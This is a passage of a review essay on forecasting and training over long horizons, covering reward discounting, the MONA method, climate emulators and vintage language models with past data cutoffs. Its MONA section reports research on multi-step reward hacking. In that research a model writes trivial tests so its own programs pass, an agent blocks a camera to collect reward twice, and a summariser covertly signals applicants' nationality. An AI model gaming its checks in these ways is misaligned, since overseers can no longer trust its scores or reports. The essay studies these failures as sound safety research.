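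The two values of γ, 0.99 and 1, are also far apart for answers that can run to 28,672 tokens. At 0.99, the first 460 tokens carry 99% of the weight. Yet when Wang and colleagues scored only the beginnings of answers, the scores best distinguished correct from incorrect answers when those beginnings were around 1,500 to 3,000 tokens long. A value such as 0.9995, with an effective horizon of 2,000 tokens, might therefore work better than either. The experiment shows that weighting all the feedback equally can make training fail, but it does not show at what value between 0.99 and 1 training begins to fail.

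The discount applies to a teacher's comments within one answer. It tells us nothing directly about consequences that a user experiences afterwards.

### Letting raters see what happened

Training can also take later consequences into account by delaying the rating. Liang and colleagues did this with the shopping chatbot that learned from ratings given after a simulated outcome, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). Each piece of advice still gets a single rating, so the chatbot does not have to learn from a long chain of rewards, but the rating now reflects that outcome.

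Human participants were similarly satisfied with this chatbot and the one trained on immediate ratings until they learned whether their purchase met their needs. An evaluation that stopped at the purchase decision would therefore have missed the benefit.

Simulation avoids the wait for real outcomes, but the rater sees only the consequences that the simulation includes. It is fairly easy to simulate whether a television has the resolution a customer asked for. To train the tutoring assistant this way, the company would need to simulate how different kinds of help affect a pupil's algebra two years later. Nobody could check that simulation without following real pupils for two years.

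### Rewarding foresight without showing the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind took almost the opposite approach in *MONA*. They were concerned that a system trained on outcomes may learn to produce ones that look good but that its developers would not want, which is called reward hacking. The paper focuses on reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action makes a later one score well.

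Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for every later reward that it helps to produce, discounted by γ. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, instead credits the action at step i with only

r_I(i) + r_A(i),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model but must give this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The optimisation is myopic, equivalent to γ = 0, and all the foresight comes from the overseer.

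In the main experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass. A second language model rated these tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but deliberately not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The first model then wrote the program and received a score from 0 to 1 for the share of its own tests that the program passed.

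The following invented numbers show why the two training methods differ.

| Tests written | Rating of tests | Program's score | Credit for tests, ordinary training | Credit for tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA gives trivial and thorough tests the same credit here, so it doesn't encourage thoroughness, but it also doesn't train away whatever thoroughness the model started with.

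Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method, using identical ratings. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but too simple, such as sets in which every test had the same expected output. Its programs scored higher than those from MONA training on the model's own tests, but lower on a separate set of high-quality tests. Ordinary training also led to multi-step cheating in two other environments, a loan-review task and a small grid world, and MONA avoided it in both.

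The coding experiment was somewhat artificial. The model could already solve many of the problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this subtly affects what the model tries during training.

In the grid world, the researchers varied the horizon gradually. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera meant to detect when the agent had finished, which let it collect the reward twice. A one-step horizon was enough for good behaviour when the overseer's judgements were accurate. When the researchers added noise to those judgements, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they still found a horizon at which it succeeded without cheating.

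MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the coding task, a model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Flattery is another example, since a single flattering reply can earn a high rating. A model trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

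The MONA paper also discusses the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues. This method may help against flattery, which MONA does not address, but it puts outcomes back into the reward. In the paper's loan-review task, a model had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a fixed copy then decided whether to grant the loan. When the approval reward depended on an outcome, the quality of that decision, the summarising model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary.

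The tutoring company's choice depends partly on which mistakes it more wants to avoid. If it rewards the assistant according to an exam two years later, the assistant may learn ways to raise exam marks that teachers would reject. If experienced teachers instead approve each reply in advance, as in MONA, the assistant has no incentive to do this. It can become as far-sighted as the teachers, but it learns nothing about late effects they haven't anticipated.

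### Short rewards inside a longer process

Rewarding only the present step does not always keep a system's behaviour short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020 by studying what they call auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system's outputs change its later inputs. A recommender causes such a shift when its choices alter users' tastes or drive some users away. An objective that counts only the next click should give it no incentive to cause these changes.

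"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" describes a simple test in which one action gives a better reward now and another makes the next situation more favourable. A learner that follows a one-step objective should pass by always taking the better reward now. Some learners passed until the researchers added an outer process that compared learners over longer periods and copied settings from the successful ones. The learners could then sacrifice immediate reward for a better situation later. Some learners trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the test even without an outer process.

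In the test, giving up a little now for more later is harmless and even sensible. This behavior matters because a recommender might improve its future inputs by making its users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues say that the incentive already existed and the change in training revealed it.

They fixed this by moving learners between several copies of the environment, so that each one usually faced situations that other learners had created. A learner then no longer benefited from improving the next situation, and the learners passed the test. This is easy in a simulation, but a company would find it harder to keep a recommender from serving the same users again, especially if all copies of the recommender share what they learn.

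The result limits what a developer can conclude from a training formula with γ = 0. MONA removes the incentive within the formula, but not the effect of any later selection between versions of a model. The experiment used very small learners, so it shows that this effect can occur, but not how strong it is in commercial systems.

### From steps to years

In several of these experiments an intermediate horizon worked best, but for different reasons. In the brain recordings and the mathematics answers, much of the late signal was unreliable. In the robot tasks the late signal was accurate but highly variable, and a better estimate removed most of the difficulty. In the coding task it was precise but measured the wrong thing. Better algorithms and more data can help with noise, but they may make the coding problem worse, because a stronger learner finds more ways to score well on a faulty measure.

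The time spans are short. The table gives the furthest point at which the researchers scored a result.

| Experiment | One step | Furthest point scored |
|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 20 milliseconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Electricity transformers | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
| Global weather | 6 hours | 18 days |
| Sea surface temperature | 10 days | 50 days |
| Robot visiting zones | one movement command | 2,000 steps |
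| Mathematics answers | one token | 28,672 tokens |
| Programs with self-written tests | one reply | 2 steps |

Training over a longer period does not have to involve more steps. The noise in the total reward and the roughness of the training error both grow with the number of steps, however much time each step covers. A developer who summarised each month of tutoring as a single step could cover two years in 24 steps, fewer than in most of these experiments. But each summary would have to include the information that matters later, which is difficult if nobody yet knows what that information is.

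As with other slow processes, there would also be very few completed examples. Following many pupils at once would help with differences between pupils, but not with a syllabus change that affects all of them. None of these experiments had this problem, because the researchers could run another simulation, sample another answer or use a record that already contained many complete examples.

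## Climate models trained on the present climate

Climate forecasting directly tests whether a system trained on present data can foresee the long run. The laws of physics stay the same as the planet warms, and a fixed mechanism is one of the conditions for forecasting far ahead from a short record. But warming pushes temperature and humidity beyond the values in that record. Governments also want projections for 2050 or 2100, and Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) note in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* that these dates are far beyond what anyone can check directly.

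Physical climate models calculate the behaviour of the atmosphere from equations, which takes so much computing that researchers can run only a limited number of simulations. Climate emulators need much less computing because they learn from data, either a physical model's output or a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. Several of the studies below use data from 1979 onwards from a reanalysis called ERA5.

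### Stable runs and correct runs

Many emulators use iterated forecasting, often in six-hour steps. Each input describes the atmosphere at one moment, with values for temperature, wind and humidity at each point on a grid. A run from October 1978 to December 2024 takes about 67,600 such steps.

DLESyM, an emulator from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, was trained to reduce its errors over 24 hours, or four steps. This period is much shorter than the decades its users want to know about.

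Developers have made good progress in keeping accumulated errors from breaking the simulation, and several emulators now run for decades without failing. But a stable run can still settle at the wrong temperature. Suppose that at each step the air over a continent closes a tenth of the gap to a resting temperature, which rises by 1°C for every degree the ocean warms, but an emulator has learned a rise of only 0.7°C. If the ocean stayed within 0.3°C of its average in the training data, this flaw added less than 0.01°C to the error at any one step. With an ocean 4°C warmer, the emulator remains stable but settles 1.2°C too cold.

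*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that a smaller short-range error does not guarantee a more accurate simulation of the average climate or of the response to warming.

### NeuralGCM and ACE2 with warmer oceans

Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, compared eight AI models on runs of this kind. Developers trained the models on ERA5 data up to 2014 and kept 2015 to 2024 for testing. Each model received the recorded sea surface temperatures and simulated the atmosphere above them. Most reproduced the recorded average climate more closely than a conventional physical model did, but the physical model had not been fitted to ERA5.

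The researchers then raised the temperature of every ocean by 2°C and by 4°C. No observations exist for such a world, so they judged the results mainly against the physical model, which predicts that land will warm more than the sea.

| Model | Method | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to warmer oceans |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Physical equations with learned parts | Followed fairly well | Close to the physical model |
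| DLESyM | Learned, six-hour steps | Followed fairly well | Close to the physical model |
| ArchesWeather (two versions) | Learned, daily averages | Followed fairly well | No extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Learned, six-hour steps | Underestimated | Land cooled |
| cBottle-1.3 | Learned, separate snapshots | Underestimated | Land cooled |
| MD-1.5 | Learned, one-month steps | Underestimated | Land cooled |

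It is physically implausible for land to cool while the oceans warm. The cBottle result also shows that instability isn't the only problem, because the model generates each snapshot from the sea temperatures, so errors can't build up from one step to the next. Longer steps didn't solve the problem for MD-1.5 either. It needs only 555 steps for the whole run, but it had just 360 months of training data.

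NeuralGCM's physical equations may explain its good result, but DLESyM did about as well without them. DLESyM may have benefited from land inputs that warmed along with the ocean, because its developers fill the gaps in the sea temperature map by extending ocean values across the continents. It may also have benefited from training data that included the first 18 months of the test decade. Henn and colleagues doubt that the treatment of land explains the whole pattern, since ACE2.1 needed no filled-in values and still cooled the land.

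The organisers did not let ACE2.1 or any other model use carbon dioxide as an input, because the gas rises so steadily that a model can infer the date from it and memorise when particular events, such as major El Niños, occurred. An earlier version of ACE2 that used carbon dioxide followed the historical warming, and Henn and colleagues think removing carbon dioxide probably explains the difference between the two versions. But carbon dioxide and temperature rose together throughout the record, so a model could reproduce the trend without having learned how either affects the atmosphere.

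The models that tracked the warming of the test decade also did not cool the land in the warmer world. A model's results on a held-out decade therefore seem to give some information about how it will behave in more extreme conditions, although seven models are too few to establish a rule.

### How far the climate has already moved

Real warming varies from place to place, which makes a uniformly warmer ocean an artificial test. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, looked for a more realistic one. They first measured how much the atmosphere has changed since 1979–1988, using energy distance:

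ED = 2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

Here X and X′ are two months drawn at random from the first period, Y and Y′ are two from the second, and E‖…‖ is the average distance between a pair of months. The formula compares the distances between months from different periods with the distances between months from the same period. It gives zero only if both periods have the same distribution.

Suppose a town's monthly temperature in the first period is 10°C half the time and 12°C the other half. Two months drawn at random from that period differ by 1°C on average, because half of such pairs match and half differ by 2°C. If the temperatures in the later period are 11°C and 13°C, equally often, months from different periods differ by 1.5°C on average, so the energy distance is 2 × 1.5 − 1 − 1 = 1. If the later temperatures are 20°C and 22°C instead, the energy distance is 18.

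Stanley-Clamp and colleagues applied this to global monthly averages of four quantities: air temperature, precipitation, water vapour, and the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, which rises as the air below warms and expands. They pooled the months from 1979–1988 with those from a later period, split them at random 1,000 times, and counted how often a random split gave a distance as large as the one between the actual periods. The later the period, the less often this happened, and two other measures of distance showed the same trend. The test treats months as interchangeable, but neighbouring months resemble each other, so it somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. Still, the steady trend is consistent with warming.

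### Seasons as a stand-in for warming

The researchers proposed testing emulators on a season missing from their training data. An emulator trained only on winters would have to handle warmer, wetter air in summer, while the laws of physics stay the same. This is the covariate shift described earlier. Climate scientists already use seasons in a similar way. For example, they use the extra sunlight that the ground absorbs as snow retreats each spring to help estimate the same effect under long-term warming.

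To check whether seasons can stand in for warming, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues generated 200 designs for a small neural network that estimates a month's precipitation at one place from temperature, water vapour and the 500-hectopascal height. They trained each design twice, first on every month of 1979–1988 and then, in a separate copy, on only the cooler season of all years. They tested the first copy on 2019–2025 and the second on the warmer season.

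In three of the four regions, designs that did better on the unfamiliar season tended to do better on the later climate. The link was unreliable where warming had changed conditions too little to separate good designs from bad ones. Developers can spot such cases in advance by checking whether the ratio of test error to training error varies much between designs.

The seasonal test may therefore help developers choose between designs, but they cannot tell from a good ranking how large the errors will be in 2080. The task was also much simpler than a climate projection, because each network made a single estimate and never used its own output as input.

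### 336 models on unfamiliar seasons

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues then used seasons to test more capable emulators of clouds, radiation and other processes too small for a global model's grid. In use, a physical model would compute the large-scale weather and the emulator would compute the rest. The training data came from ClimSim, a ten-year simulation with a steady climate. They tested seven designs, including the five best entries in a public competition.

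The researchers trained every design on each of four seasons in each of four regions, with three random starting points, which gave 336 models. Testing every model on the three seasons it hadn't seen gave 1,008 results. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they divided each model's error by the error of a model trained on the test season itself. If a winter-trained model has an error of 0.6 in summer and a summer-trained one has 0.5, the relative error is 1.2.

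Relative error tended to rise with energy distance in all four regions and for all seven designs. The correlations by design ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, so distance explained only part of the variation. Models trained on winter or summer predicted radiation better in spring than in autumn, although spring was further away by energy distance. Energy distance combines many variables, and spring was closer in those that matter most for radiation. For one cloud variable, autumn-trained models predicted summer better than summer-trained models did, because autumn included most of the summer conditions and more extremes.

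The experiment shows that an emulator can be highly accurate under familiar conditions and still be substantially sensitive to a change of season, even when the mechanism has not changed. The paper's conclusion that no current emulator has learned the underlying physics well enough to go beyond its training data is too broad, because none of the 336 models was tested on a warmer climate and the designs did not include NeuralGCM or ACE2.

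### Splitting a model along physical lines

One possible remedy is to divide the problem into parts whose behaviour stays the same, so that new conditions only combine those parts differently. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tried this on two quantities, the sunlight absorbed at the ground and the heat radiation reaching it from above. They built a simple physical model with 38 adjustable values and separate formulas for clear and cloudy skies. They then replaced the formulas with four small neural networks, one for each quantity under each type of sky. Each network received only the inputs relevant to its task, and the physical model's estimate of cloudiness determined each network's weight.

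The physical model lost the least accuracy when the season changed, but it was the least accurate in the season it was trained on. The split network fell between the physical model and the ordinary neural networks on both measures. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues show the improvement as curves and give no overall percentage. They report in an appendix that the ordinary network remained more accurate in every season tested.

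A network can have a lower relative error and still make worse forecasts. Suppose that in an unfamiliar season the ordinary network's error is 1.6, compared with 1.0 if it had trained on that season, while the split network's errors are 1.8 and 1.5. The split network counts as more robust because its relative error is 1.2, against 1.6 for the ordinary network, but the ordinary network is still the better choice for forecasting. The split network might forecast better under a larger shift, since the ordinary network gets worse faster, but whether warming is large enough for that cannot be judged from seasons of a steady climate.

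### From emissions to climate

Another type of emulator estimates temperature and precipitation directly from human emissions of gases and particles, without simulating the weather. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained three such emulators on simulations of 1850–2014. The researchers then tested the emulators on 2015–2023 and on two pathways to 2100, one with rapid cuts in emissions (SSP1-2.6) and one with heavy use of fossil fuels (SSP5-8.5). The tests measure agreement with physical models, whose output served as the correct answers.

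The table gives the change in error, compared with held-out months from 1850–2014, for simulations by one physical model, EC-Earth3.

| Emulator and quantity | 2015–2023 | Low emissions | High emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, temperature | −2.9% | −3.6% | −3.9% |
| ConvLSTM, temperature | −3.6% | −4.2% | −4.6% |
| ClimaX, temperature | +4.8% | +4.6% | +8.2% |
| U-Net, precipitation | +2.3% | +4.2% | +7.2% |
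| ConvLSTM, precipitation | +1.9% | +3.8% | +6.7% |
| ClimaX, precipitation | +5.2% | +4.8% | +8.4% |

The largest increase in error, 8.44%, was for ClimaX's precipitation estimates under high emissions. ClimaX is a large model first trained on a broad archive of climate simulations. It had the lowest error of the three models throughout but lost the most accuracy under new conditions. Its earlier training may also have included simulations from the climate models used to produce the correct answers, a problem similar to later text leaking into tests of language models.

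ClimaX's precipitation error rose by 8% over a century of heavy emissions, from 0.793 to 0.860. Such percentages are almost no guide to how a good emulator would cope, because the emulators tested were poor to begin with and had little accuracy to lose. Agana Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the emulators' errors ranged from 0.8 to 1.1 even on familiar data, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for leading emulators. The contrast between temperature and precipitation is more informative, because it suggests that a test on temperature alone would make emulators look more dependable than they are.

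Agana Navarro and colleagues also argue that climate change alters the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y | X), which Stanley-Clamp and colleagues treat as fixed. Both views can be right, because the emulators have different inputs. Physical laws connect the full state of the atmosphere and oceans to what happens next, but this year's emissions and carbon dioxide level alone do not determine this year's climate, because the oceans respond slowly. At the same carbon dioxide level, the world is cooler while the level is rising quickly than after it has been steady for a century. A fixed mechanism is therefore of limited use when an emulator's inputs leave out something the mechanism depends on.

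### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation by removing strong storms from a model's training data. They trained the weather model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every moment at which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms.

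The models then forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. The control version did about as well as the one trained on everything. The version trained without strong storms barely went below 980. When a forecast started from a cyclone already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the cyclone would weaken. A few of its runs reached 970, but only because the simulation was breaking down.

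A forecaster could not have seen this problem in the usual scores, because the version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

Other versions were trained without the strong storms of just one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They did much better in that region than the version trained without strong tropical cyclones from anywhere, and for many storms they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. Training on strong cyclones from elsewhere had evidently helped. The version trained without any strong tropical cyclones still had plenty of equally low pressures in its training data, from storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help. Those storms draw their energy from differences in air temperature, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour.

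Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts respected a basic balance in cyclones between the pressure that pulls air inwards and the effects of its rotation. The forecasts did not respect this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the model had trained on the full record. That model still forecast strong cyclones fairly well, so good forecasts of this kind don't prove that a model has learned the physics.

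The experiment used one model, which is no longer among the best. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other models that learn in a similar way, but they also cite work by Rackow and co-authors in which AI weather models kept fairly good short-range accuracy under climate change. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with a leading physical forecasting system. Google DeepMind's FGN gave better forecasts of a cyclone's position for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, although it still tended to underestimate peak winds. Its training data included strong cyclones, so this result shows progress on rare storms but does not show whether FGN could predict unprecedented ones. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and co-authors in which physical models still did better on record-breaking extremes.

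In Smart Cities Dive (2026), Sun suggests linking AI models with physical simulations to improve forecasts of rare events. Simulations could supply examples of storms that nobody has yet observed, so the AI model would not have to extrapolate.

### How far this carries over to social forecasting

Climate researchers know the governing laws and can test a model on a simulated warmer world. A company forecasting how a tutoring chatbot will affect pupils has no comparable laws or simulator, and the relation between homework and learning may change as pupils adapt. The failures of climate emulators are therefore more relevant to such forecasts than their successes. If a model predicts poorly outside the range of its training data when the mechanism is fixed, it is unlikely to do better when the mechanism changes. NeuralGCM's good result, however, may depend on equations that have no counterpart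 for schools.

Seasonal testing would also lose much of its value. Summer data can test a climate model's forecasts for a warmer climate because the same physics governs both. The company could train a model on autumn terms and test it on summer terms, which would show whether it still works during exams and holidays. But nothing similar guarantees that a model that works for the summer term will work for pupils who have used chatbots since they were six.

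The cyclone experiment is more encouraging, since examples from another ocean partly replaced the missing ones. Precedents in a language model's training text might similarly make up for gaps in local records, but close precedents are hard to recognise. Storms outside the tropics had similar pressure but a different mechanism, so meteorologists could explain why they didn't help. Educators have no equally reliable theory for judging which earlier classroom technology a chatbot resembles.

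Climate scientists avoid some of this difficulty by assuming two emission pathways instead of forecasting what people will do. The emulators only estimate what would follow from each. Social forecasters can do something similar by separating the stable parts of a problem from the changeable ones. A school can use its current number of fourteen-year-olds to predict fairly safely how many sixteen-year-olds it will have in two years. It can then estimate the effects if half of them, or nearly all of them, use a chatbot every day, without predicting which will happen.

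## Language models whose data stop at a past date

Social forecasters have no counterpart to climate simulations, but they can test vintage language models, which are trained only on text from before a past date, against what happened later. If a model's text stops in 1930, they can check its forecasts up to ninety years ahead without waiting for the outcome. According to highload.tech's *Вінтажний чат-бот*, David Duvenaud, who helped build one of these models, says one of its purposes is to test long-range forecasting methods.

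### Talkie's surprise at later events

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States.

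An early test of the model's foresight used nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". The researchers calculated how improbable, or surprising, each description was according to the model and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose for events after the model's data cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The test follows earlier work on TLM-1, a model that learns how language changes over time, from Duderstadt and Helm's *A Model of the Language Process* (2026).

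Surprise is measured in bits per byte. If a language model gave the actual next token a probability of p, that token's surprise is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024. Bits per byte is the total for all the tokens divided by the length of the text in bytes. An ordinary English letter, space or full stop takes one byte.

Suppose a model reads "The bank has closed."

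| Token | Probability | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| bank | 1/256 | 8 |
| has | 1/4 | 2 |
| closed | 1/32 | 5 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 20 bits for 20 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. If the model had assigned the closure a much lower probability, and so gave "closed" a probability of 1/1,024, the score would be 1.25. If the sentence were instead "The bank has shut." and the model gave "shut" a probability of 1/128, the score would be 22 bits for 18 bytes, or 1.22, even though the event is the same. Changing the verb raises the score almost as much as making the closure much less likely.

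### Unexpected events and unexpected words

The number of bits in a description is roughly

−log₂ P(event) − log₂ P(wording | event).

Only the first term concerns foresight, and it is usually small. If the model gave an event a one-in-a-thousand chance, the event adds about 10 bits, or 0.1 bits per byte in a 100-byte description. The rest comes from names, numbers and phrases. For example, a model certain that people would reach the Moon in 1969 still could not have predicted the name Neil Armstrong.

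Talkie's rising surprise may therefore reflect unfamiliar vocabulary as much as unforeseen events. The plateau could mean that the model predicts the 2000s about as well as the 1960s, or that most of the names and subjects were already unfamiliar by the 1960s, so the score had little further to rise.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. For their own model, TypewriterLM, and for other vintage models including talkie, surprise began to rise around each model's cutoff. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed flat and fell slightly for recent events. The rise in the vintage models is therefore not simply due to descriptions of recent events being harder to predict, but this comparison, like the earlier one, does not show whether the rise comes from unfamiliar events or unfamiliar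 words.

Another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how much wording can affect a model's score on a test of picking the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept only scenes about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern language model rewrite them in older prose. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, Talkie's hardly changed, and that of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

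*Chronologic* (2026), a newer test of how well models represent the past, found the same problem when it scored answers by their probability. Talkie's base version came first in every category, and some modern models did worse than random guessing because they assigned higher probabilities to modern-sounding wrong answers than to authentic old ones. Other scores in the paper reverse the order. On knowledge of the past, for example, the modern model Kimi K3 scored 94.4 and the chat version of talkie scored 22.6. *Chronologic* does not test forecasting, but a forecasting test that scored answers by the probability of their wording would have the same weakness.

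One remedy is to compare two descriptions that differ only in the outcome, such as a Republican and a Democratic victory in the 1952 presidential election. This would also correct a second flaw in the surprise test, which is that the list includes only events that happened. A model that assigned a high probability to any war or invention would score well on such a list despite being a poor forecaster.

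Asking the chat version directly has produced contradictory answers. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie answered that a second world war was unlikely and described a 2026 of steamships and railways. In a user's test reported in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, the model predicted that a world war would come in 1936 and that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a single answer is poor evidence of what a model predicts. Researchers would have to ask the same question many times or ask for a probability. Duvenaud also says that the model apparently can't work out its own cutoff date, so it may not treat a question about 1936 as a question about the future.

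### What the modern twin controls for

A vintage model may forecast badly because it learned too little about its own time, rather than because foresight is limited. When Luo and colleagues asked about events from before each model's cutoff, the chat version of talkie gave the right year and some other correct detail for 34.5% of them. TypewriterLM did so for 6.2% at best. A well-read person in 1930 would have had a much better basis for a forecast.

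Levine and colleagues measured part of this handicap by training a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. Talkie scored lower on average than the twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

The remaining gap probably comes partly from poor transcriptions of old text. Nothing from 1930 was published digitally, so software has to transcribe scanned pages, and it makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, models trained on these transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

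The twin can't serve as a control for forecasting, because its training text describes what happened after 1930. It is more useful for testing whether a model can handle something absent from its data. Given a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, vintage models wrote some correct programs, but these were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than their modern twins but improved slowly with scale.

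Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but in September their page still listed it as planned. They also intend to measure how forecasts improve with model size and worsen at longer horizons, which a single chart of surprise can't show.

### Text from after the cutoff

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. It also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This is temporal leakage, where information from after the supposed cutoff has reached the model.

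Leaks can occur when a library catalogue gives the wrong date for a modern document, when an old book carries a modern introduction, or when modern text-recognition software inserts modern facts while transcribing old pages. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way the catalogue dates journals. The recorded date can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s may be labelled as a nineteenth-century text.

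Training a model to hold a conversation creates more ways for modern influence to enter. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used modern Claude models to judge answers and generate practice conversations. After conversational training, an earlier version of talkie answered in the style of modern web lists. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues limited answers to words from a source passage written before 1913 and a short list of function words such as "the".

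Luo and colleagues detected few leaks. Even under a lenient standard, the chat version of talkie showed real knowledge of only 0.9% of the 1,025 events after its cutoff, or about nine. If these leaks gave nine of 1,025 forecasts a perfect Brier score instead of 0.25, the average would fall by only about 0.002. But one leak can ruin a test about a single event, such as whether the model could predict the Second World War. The method also misses knowledge that affects a model's forecasts but that the model cannot state.

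### Models with other cutoffs

Several groups have built vintage models for different purposes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, compares some of them. The table adds details from Luo and colleagues and from the developers of ChronoGPT-Instruct.

| Model | Adjustable values | Training text | Cutoff | Origin or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 | Tests of forecasting and of learning new tasks |
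| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | Historical language, prevention of leaks |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, 1913 to 1946 | A team of economic historians |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | Similar to a 1.8-billion model | About 70 billion tokens | Every year, 1999 to 2024 | Financial forecasting |
| TiMaGPT | Same as GPT-2 small | Wikipedia and news | Twelve, 2011 to 2022 | Forecasting without later knowledge |

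With a family of models such as Ranke-4B, unlike with talkie alone, researchers could give the same description of an event in 1950 to models whose data stop in 1913 and in 1946. Because the wording would be identical, the difference in the models' surprise would better show how foresight declines with distance in time. Style would still partly confound the comparison, because the later model has also read prose closer to that of 1950.

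If an analyst asks a modern model whether a 2010 headline was good news for a company, the model's training data may already include what happened to the share price. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each year to avoid this. They checked for leaks by giving each model a list of presidents and asking for the next name. No model correctly named a president who took office after its cutoff.

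He and colleagues take this as a sign that nothing leaked. But a model with some foresight would occasionally guess right, so the same result also suggests that these models have little ability to predict elections. A test like this can't easily both detect foresight and rule out leakage.

He and colleagues then had the models trade on company news from 2007 to 2023. The models' Sharpe ratio, a measure of average return relative to its variability, was 0.95, compared with 1.76 for a modern model. They conclude that at least 54% of the apparent ability to predict returns from news is real. The other 46% may come from the modern model's exposure to later data or from its greater ability. The forecasts covered only the next trading day, so the results are little evidence of whether models can foresee distant consequences.

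### Telling a modern model to ignore what it knows

Training a model from scratch is expensive, and the result is much less capable than current models. It would be far easier to instruct a leading model to answer as if it were 1930. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such instructions work, using nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

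The researchers divided the questions into two groups. One had been settled before any of the models' cutoffs, so the models had probably seen the answers, and the other had been settled after all of the cutoffs. The models were told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, a date before any of the questions had been settled. A model that could set its later knowledge aside should have done equally well on both groups.

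The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the first group. The reduction ranged from 33% for politics and international affairs to 91% for business questions. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are harder to suppress. If so, the method is least reliable for the famous events people would most want to test.

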